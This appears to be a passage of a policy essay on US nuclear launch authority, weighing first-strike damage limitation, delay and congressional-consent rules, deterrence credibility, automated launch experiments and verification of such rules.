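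The best case for striking first is that, if a nuclear attack is coming anyway, destroying most of the opponent's weapons could save millions of people even though some weapons get through. Let D be the damage if the opponent fires its whole force, d the damage from the weapons that survive an American first strike, and q the chance that the opponent will attack if left alone. If the opponent always retaliates with everything it has left, striking first gives a loss of d, while holding back gives an expected loss of q × D. Striking first therefore reduces the expected damage only if q is greater than d ÷ D.

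Suppose a strike today would cut the damage to 20 per cent of D, but the opponent is dispersing its launchers and a strike tomorrow would cut it only to 60 per cent. A president who thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of attack has a reason to strike today but not tomorrow. In his estimate, waiting a day doubles the expected loss, from 20 to 40 per cent of D. A mandatory 24-hour wait would cause that increase, and defenders of damage limitation are right that it could be enormous.

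They can also argue that such strikes are more feasible than critics admit. In an exchange of letters about China, Green and Long maintain that American damage-limitation capabilities are far more technically plausible in a long arms race than their opponents conclude, and that they could make a vital contribution to American strategy. The Cold War offers some support for their view. Winter-Levy cites their research on the period, when the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than people usually acknowledge, though never good enough for a disarming strike.

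More accurate missiles might strengthen the case by making smaller warheads sufficient. Pimpale estimates that a strike with such weapons could kill tens of thousands instead of millions. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, also makes an argument from deterrence, citing Vipin Narang's "downdraft effect", in which fear of what might happen at the strategic level makes an opponent more reluctant to start a local war.

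Glaser and Fetter (2016), in *Should the United States Reject MAD?*, disagree with Green and Long about China. (MAD is mutually assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked.) They argue that preserving the ability to limit damage from a Chinese attack is technologically infeasible, would add nothing to American deterrence, and would raise both tension with China and the risk of escalation in a crisis. Much of the disagreement is over whether China could hide its mobile missiles from American surveillance. Better AI strengthens Green and Long's case by making the missiles easier to find, but cheap decoys and more launchers make that harder.

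The inequality supports the critics' case when the opponent's force is large. A few surviving weapons aimed at the biggest cities would do far more damage than their share of the arsenal suggests, so a strike that destroyed 90 per cent of the warheads would leave d well above 10 per cent of D. Against Russia, d might be so close to D that the president would have to be almost certain of an attack before striking first. In the earlier example, seeing an opponent disperse its missiles raised the chance of attack only from 5 to about 7 per cent. The calculation also leaves out the people the American strike would kill, and counting them would raise the threshold further.

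American policy may be moving away from damage limitation. The Center for Global Security Research (2026), part of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, still described it as having a role in US strategy and as one way the United States differs from its rivals. But in August, the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) reported that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon official leading a review of nuclear strategy, wanted to de-emphasise the requirement without necessarily dropping it. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks recommends the same change, partly because the United States would no longer have to target every Chinese and Russian nuclear weapon.

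If the Pentagon adopted that change, a fixed wait before first use would be less of a disadvantage against Russia and China. North Korea would still be the hardest case, because a fast strike might destroy most of its arsenal and missile defences might stop some of the rest. A president who believed North Korea was about to fire would therefore have a serious reason to resist a 24-hour rule. North Korean leaders would know this, which would give them an equally serious reason not to wait that long before firing.

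## Would these rules weaken deterrence?

Deterrence discourages an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains. A rule that slowed the president would weaken deterrence if opponents concluded that an American nuclear response was less likely. The United States threatens to answer both conventional invasions and nuclear attacks with nuclear weapons. Limits on first use could weaken the threat against conventional invasion, while a delay after a warning could weaken only the threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack.

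A new obstacle to nuclear use does the most damage to a threat that was already barely believable. Suppose an attacker would gain 1 unit from success and lose 50 if the United States replied with nuclear weapons. Attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of that reply is below 2 per cent. If a validation period cut the expected chance of retaliation from 95 to 85 per cent, the attacker's expected loss would fall from 47.5 to 42.5, and a nuclear attack would still make no sense. If a consent rule cut the expected chance of first use on behalf of a small ally from 4 to 1 per cent, the expected loss would fall from 2 to 0.5, and an invasion might look worthwhile. The example leaves out the conventional forces that the invader would also face.

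### Could an opponent attack during the wait?

An opponent that learned of a planned first use might strike during the 24-hour wait. But a nuclear strike would end the wait, because the rule applies only to first use, and American submarines could then retaliate. The opponent would gain from attacking during the wait only if it could disarm the United States or was sure an American strike was coming anyway.

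A delay after a warning would give Russia hours instead of minutes to destroy the remaining silo missiles and attack command links. It would not help Russia find submarines at sea. For deterrence to fail, Russian leaders would have to risk their country's survival on keeping every submarine cut off from command throughout the delay and long afterwards.

Moniz and Nunn argue in their Nuclear Threat Initiative paper that the pressure to decide quickly comes overwhelmingly from Russia, which has a large missile force on high alert. They expect a war with China to begin with conventional fighting and develop over days or months, and they consider North Korea's arsenal too small to create the same pressure. Their judgement about China dates from 2019 and may not hold as its arsenal grows. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, cite a projection that China will go from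 roughly 600 warheads to about 1,500 by 2035.

### Would allies still trust the promise?

Extended deterrence is the promise to defend allies with nuclear weapons if necessary. Allies have always had reason to doubt it, since keeping it could lead to the destruction of American cities. A rule requiring congressional consent would give them another reason, because Congress could refuse even if the president were willing. An invader might also overrun a small country while Congress was still debating. Allies who lost confidence might build their own nuclear weapons.

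Moniz and Nunn accept that requiring Congress to authorise every nuclear use could weaken deterrence. Their plan therefore exempts the defence of the United States and its allies. The exemption covers "an attack", not only a nuclear one, so the president could still answer a conventional invasion of an ally with nuclear weapons. This preserves the US promise to defend its allies, but it also exempts the most likely kind of first use. S. 192 would require a declaration of war before nuclear first use in response to such an invasion, so allies have much more reason to object to that bill.

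Defenders of shared decisions can point to NATO, which can use nuclear weapons collectively only if all members of its council agree (Lewis and Tertrais 2019, *Pressing the Button*). But the United States, Britain and France can each also act alone, and a consent rule would restrict that option for the United States.

*The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais 2019) compares launch procedures in all nine nuclear states and finds little evidence that potential adversaries regard collective decisions as less credible. This is only weak reassurance, because the study did not measure what adversaries believe. Lewis and Tertrais also doubt that Congress should share the decision. They would instead have Congress require the president, when time allows, to confer with the vice-president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. None of the three would have a veto, so allies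 would have little reason to object.

### Who must agree in other nuclear states?

The table follows Lewis and Tertrais's January 2019 account, except where there is later evidence on North Korea. Many details are uncertain, and some may have changed.

| State | Who formally decides | Who else may take part |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | The president | The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff help prepare the authorisation; it is unclear whether either can block it |
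| China | The Central Military Commission | Probably its chairman, Xi Jinping, decides alone; he might consult other party leaders |
| Britain | The prime minister | One civilian and one military official authenticate the order; custom favours consulting ministers |
| France | The president | He need not consult anyone; the head of his military staff reportedly enters a second code |
| India | The prime minister, within a Political Council | The national security adviser may have to pass on the order |
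| Pakistan | A committee of ministers and military chiefs | The committee seeks consensus and can otherwise decide by majority vote |
| North Korea | Kim Jong Un | Senior officers may advise him |

Several of these arrangements are less collective than they look. Lewis and Tertrais count Britain and India among the states that decide collectively, but Indian military doctrine leaves the final decision to the prime minister alone, and British cabinet government is only a custom. A second person who authenticates an order, as in France, confirms that it is genuine but does not judge whether it is wise.

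Russia may come closest to the distinction American reformers want between first use and retaliation. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?*, some experts think more people have to take part if Russia uses nuclear weapons first. If so, Russian planners apparently don't believe this requirement ruins their deterrent.

Pakistan is the clearest case of a voting committee in a state that reserves the right to use nuclear weapons first. Lewis and Tertrais suspect that the armed forces would make the decision because they hold a majority. But they list five civilians, four military chiefs and the officer who runs the nuclear planning staff, which would give the military half the votes at most. Either way, a small group dominated by generals could probably agree quickly, so Pakistan offers little evidence about how requiring a legislature's approval would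 affect deterrence.

### Would a debate reveal the strike?

If Congress openly debated a nuclear strike, the opponent could hide its mobile launchers, move its leaders and put its forces on alert. Supporters of damage limitation are right that this would ruin a disarming first strike, which depends on surprise. A consent rule that involved the whole Congress would in practice rule out such strikes.

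The effect on a threat to defend an ally could be the opposite, because a threat deters only if the opponent knows about it. A vote authorising nuclear use if an invasion continued would show that the president had support and would make it embarrassing for him to back down. Asking for a vote would be risky, though, because a vote against would show the invader that it had little to fear.

The worst case is an opponent that fears losing its weapons. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law permits nuclear use when an attack on its leadership or nuclear command is "imminent", according to CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*. A televised debate in Washington about striking North Korea could by itself meet that condition. Consulting a few congressional leaders in secret would reduce the danger, although a leak might alarm North Korea more than an open debate would.

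### Would limits on automation slow the president?

*The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act is Bad Legislation*, by Curtis McGiffin and Adam Lowther in 19FortyFive, criticises a 2023 bill that would have denied federal money for any launch by an automated system without meaningful human control. They argue that hypersonic weapons are shrinking the time for detection, so the president needs machine learning to receive and send information faster. They also think that by announcing limits, the United States tells Russia and China what it will not do and gains nothing in return.

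The argument for faster information is sound, but it isn't a reason to oppose a validation period or the bill that restricts launches but not data processing. If software analyses a warning in one minute instead of five, people have four more minutes to check it. A rule would slow the president's information only if it banned AI from warning or planning, as Senator Gillibrand's bill would for nuclear targeting.

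McGiffin and Lowther want to change the order of decisions from "detect-decide-direct" to "decide-detect-direct". The president would choose responses to particular situations before any crisis, and software would help carry them out, much as doctors follow a patient's advance directive. The comparison is flawed because a doctor can examine the patient first. If software recognised the situation and started the response, a false alarm like the one in 1979 could trigger an order the president had meant for a real attack.

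They also expected no similar commitment from China, but in 2024 Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is unclear whether China will keep to that.

### What the automation experiments found

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) provides the best evidence that human control might make a state's threats somewhat less credible. The paper draws on the idea of tying one's hands. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal, but that would not stop a computer. A leader who hands the launch to a computer is like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

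In the experiment's scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. One group read that Putin would make the final decision, and the other that AI would launch automatically when Russia's warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

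Schwartz and Horowitz first tested this in September 2023 on 800 UK citizens, each of whom saw one version. Participants who read about the automated threat rated Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points more likely if NATO defied the threat than the other group did. They also rated an accidental launch over 13 points more likely. Twenty per cent of them strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 10.9 per cent of the other group.

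The second study, in February 2024, involved about 1,060 citizens and used milder wording that no longer said a computer "rather than Putin" would decide. Participants again found the automated threat more credible, but its effect on their willingness to defy Putin was not statistically significant.

The third study, in October 2024, surveyed 117 British members of Parliament, who each saw both versions. They rated the two threats almost equally credible, at about 39 per cent, but support for defying Putin was about 9 points lower when the threat was automated, a difference of roughly ten people. On the full seven-point scale, the shift was only 0.18 points, according to an earlier version of the paper (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025, *Out of the Loop*). The members saw no significant difference in the risk of accidents.

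In their article for general readers, Schwartz and Horowitz write that automated threats were more credible and made people more willing to back down, but only the first study found both effects. The members of Parliament, who are closest to real decision makers, did not find the automated threat more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest the members may have been less certain of their estimates, or may have thought an automated threat would make backing down easier to explain to voters.

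### What a state gives up by keeping humans in control

These results suggest that a state binding itself to human confirmation gives up a possible advantage in making aggressive threats, but they do not show that its threats to retaliate would be less credible. Schwartz and Horowitz tested a threat to start a nuclear war in support of an invasion, which is hard to believe coming from a human. But few opponents would doubt that an American president might respond to a nuclear attack on American cities. The experiments also compared a computer only with Putin acting alone, so they did not test the effect of a waiting period or a second official.

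An opponent believes an automated threat because nobody can stop the launch at the last moment, which also means nobody can stop it if the sensors are wrong. A NATO government might still wish its promise to Estonia were as believable, but automating the threat would bring that danger. Suppose that, over 100 crises, automation made the other side back down in five more but caused one mistaken launch. To choose automation, a leader would have to value those five victories more than avoiding one accidental nuclear strike and whatever followed it.

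The risk of an accident may help an automated threat work, since an opponent who fears an accident has another reason to give way. Making the system safer might then reduce its value for coercion. If two rivals both automated their threats, a single false alarm could start a war that neither leader chose or could stop.

### Dead Hand and North Korea's law

The Soviet Union built the best-known system for retaliating after the death of its leaders, which people call Perimetr or Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz treat the two names as the same system, but Lewis and Tertrais reserve "Dead Hand" for a fully automatic version that was never built. McGiffin and Lowther describe Perimetr as launching missiles automatically when communications fail. Lewis and Tertrais give a more restrictive account, in which officers can give the launch order only if:

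- the Kremlin or the General Staff has switched the system on;
- there have been confirmed detonations on Russian territory;
- all contact with the political and military leadership has been lost.

The officers would then send the order by launching emergency communication rockets. On this account, Perimetr combines a delay with human confirmation. It assures retaliation without requiring the president to fire on a warning, so it could reduce the pressure to launch quickly. Its weakness is that a few officers in a bunker would decide with very little information.

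North Korea's law has a much looser trigger. It provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack by hostile forces puts the command system "in danger", according to Lincoln Daily News' *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N.Korea nuclear law*. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* reports that the strike would follow an operation plan decided in advance. The attack does not have to be nuclear, and Kim does not have to be out of contact, so a conventional missile that landed near a command bunker might be enough.

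"Automatically" may mean that a designated official would order the launch if an attack killed Kim. The law does not rule out a launch by computer, and its vagueness probably helps to deter an attack on him. While he is alive, Kim keeps tight control. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) reports that a revised constitution, published in November 2026, strengthens his authority over the nuclear forces.

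The law gives other countries a reason to avoid conventional strikes near North Korean command posts, but not a good reason to adopt a similar law, because a country with submarines at sea can assure retaliation without making it automatic.

### Is a delay rule worth adopting alone?

A declaration by Nobel laureates, quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, calls on all nuclear states to involve at least two people in any decision to use nuclear weapons and to allow more time to check information. All nine states seem unlikely to agree, so the practical question is whether one should adopt these rules before the others do.

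The main benefit of a delay after a warning is that it makes a mistaken launch less likely. If the United States adopts one, Americans and Russians are both safer, even if Russia changes nothing and never believes that the rule exists. Since American submarines can retaliate later, the United States can accept the risk of adopting such a delay alone. A state with a small, vulnerable force has less reason to do so.

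A limit on first use has a second benefit, which depends on opponents believing the limit would hold. An opponent that believed this would fear a surprise attack less, and so would have less reason to fire on an ambiguous warning. Without that trust, the United States would still gain a check on its president, but the limit would do little to reassure opponents and might still raise doubts among allies.

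### What could a rival verify?

Rivals could not verify that a state was following these rules, because no foreign inspector will sit in on a missile attack conference. They could not see whether an officer had examined the raw data, which software had shaped a briefing, or whether the president had secretly suspended the rule. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) notes that states have not even clearly defined terms such as "human control". Without clear definitions, an inspector would not know what to look for.

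Rivals could see other parts of the rules. Congress could put the minimum delay and the number of people who must confirm an order into a public statute, which it could repeal only by another public vote. Kimball proposes that military officials report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations and that independent auditors check their practices. Governments could publish summaries of those audits, and their forces could rehearse the delay in exercises that rivals routinely monitor. These measures would not prove how a president would behave in a crisis, but a state would find it harder to fake all of them for years.

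Physical delays are the easiest to observe. Inspectors or satellites could check that warheads were in storage or that earth still covered a silo. China long kept its warheads apart from its missiles, which reassured other countries more than a promise could. Lewis and Tertrais point out that a submarine on patrol cannot keep them apart, so China loses some of that visible restraint as it sends armed submarines to sea.

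Openness about the rules is risky because an opponent who knows exactly who must confirm an order also knows whom to kill, deceive or blackmail. Britain partly solves this by making its procedure public but keeping secret the names of up to three deputies whom the prime minister may appoint to authorise nuclear use. The United States could likewise publish the number of people needed to confirm an order and keep the names of their substitutes secret.

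### Declaring an attack imminent

A president who wanted to avoid a first-use rule would probably announce that an attack was imminent and use the exemption, rather than break the rule openly. Moniz and Nunn admit that even careful legislation would almost certainly leave grey areas. The largest is the meaning of "imminent". North Korea's law shows how broadly such exemptions can be written. Besides imminent attacks, it allows nuclear use when that is "operationally unavoidable" to stop a war from expanding and to seize the initiative.

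AI could make it easier to support a claim that an attack is imminent. Because language models' answers vary between runs, staff who wanted a particular answer could repeat the question until they got it. A printed assessment with a high confidence score might then look like independent evidence. Any certificate of imminence should therefore include every run of the software, including those that gave a different answer.

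The rule could also make the exemption less useful. A claim of imminence might shorten a 24-hour wait to two hours instead of removing it, and the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs might both have to confirm the claim using separate sources. The president would have to name the evidence that the opponent was preparing to attack and was not merely afraid. The inspectors general of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could review the record afterwards, which might deter officials from signing a weak claim.

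If an attack really was an hour away, a two-hour minimum delay would prevent the president from striking first, though he could still retaliate. A legislature that finds that unacceptable could drop the delay and rely on the two signatures, but then a president with two compliant officials could strike within minutes.
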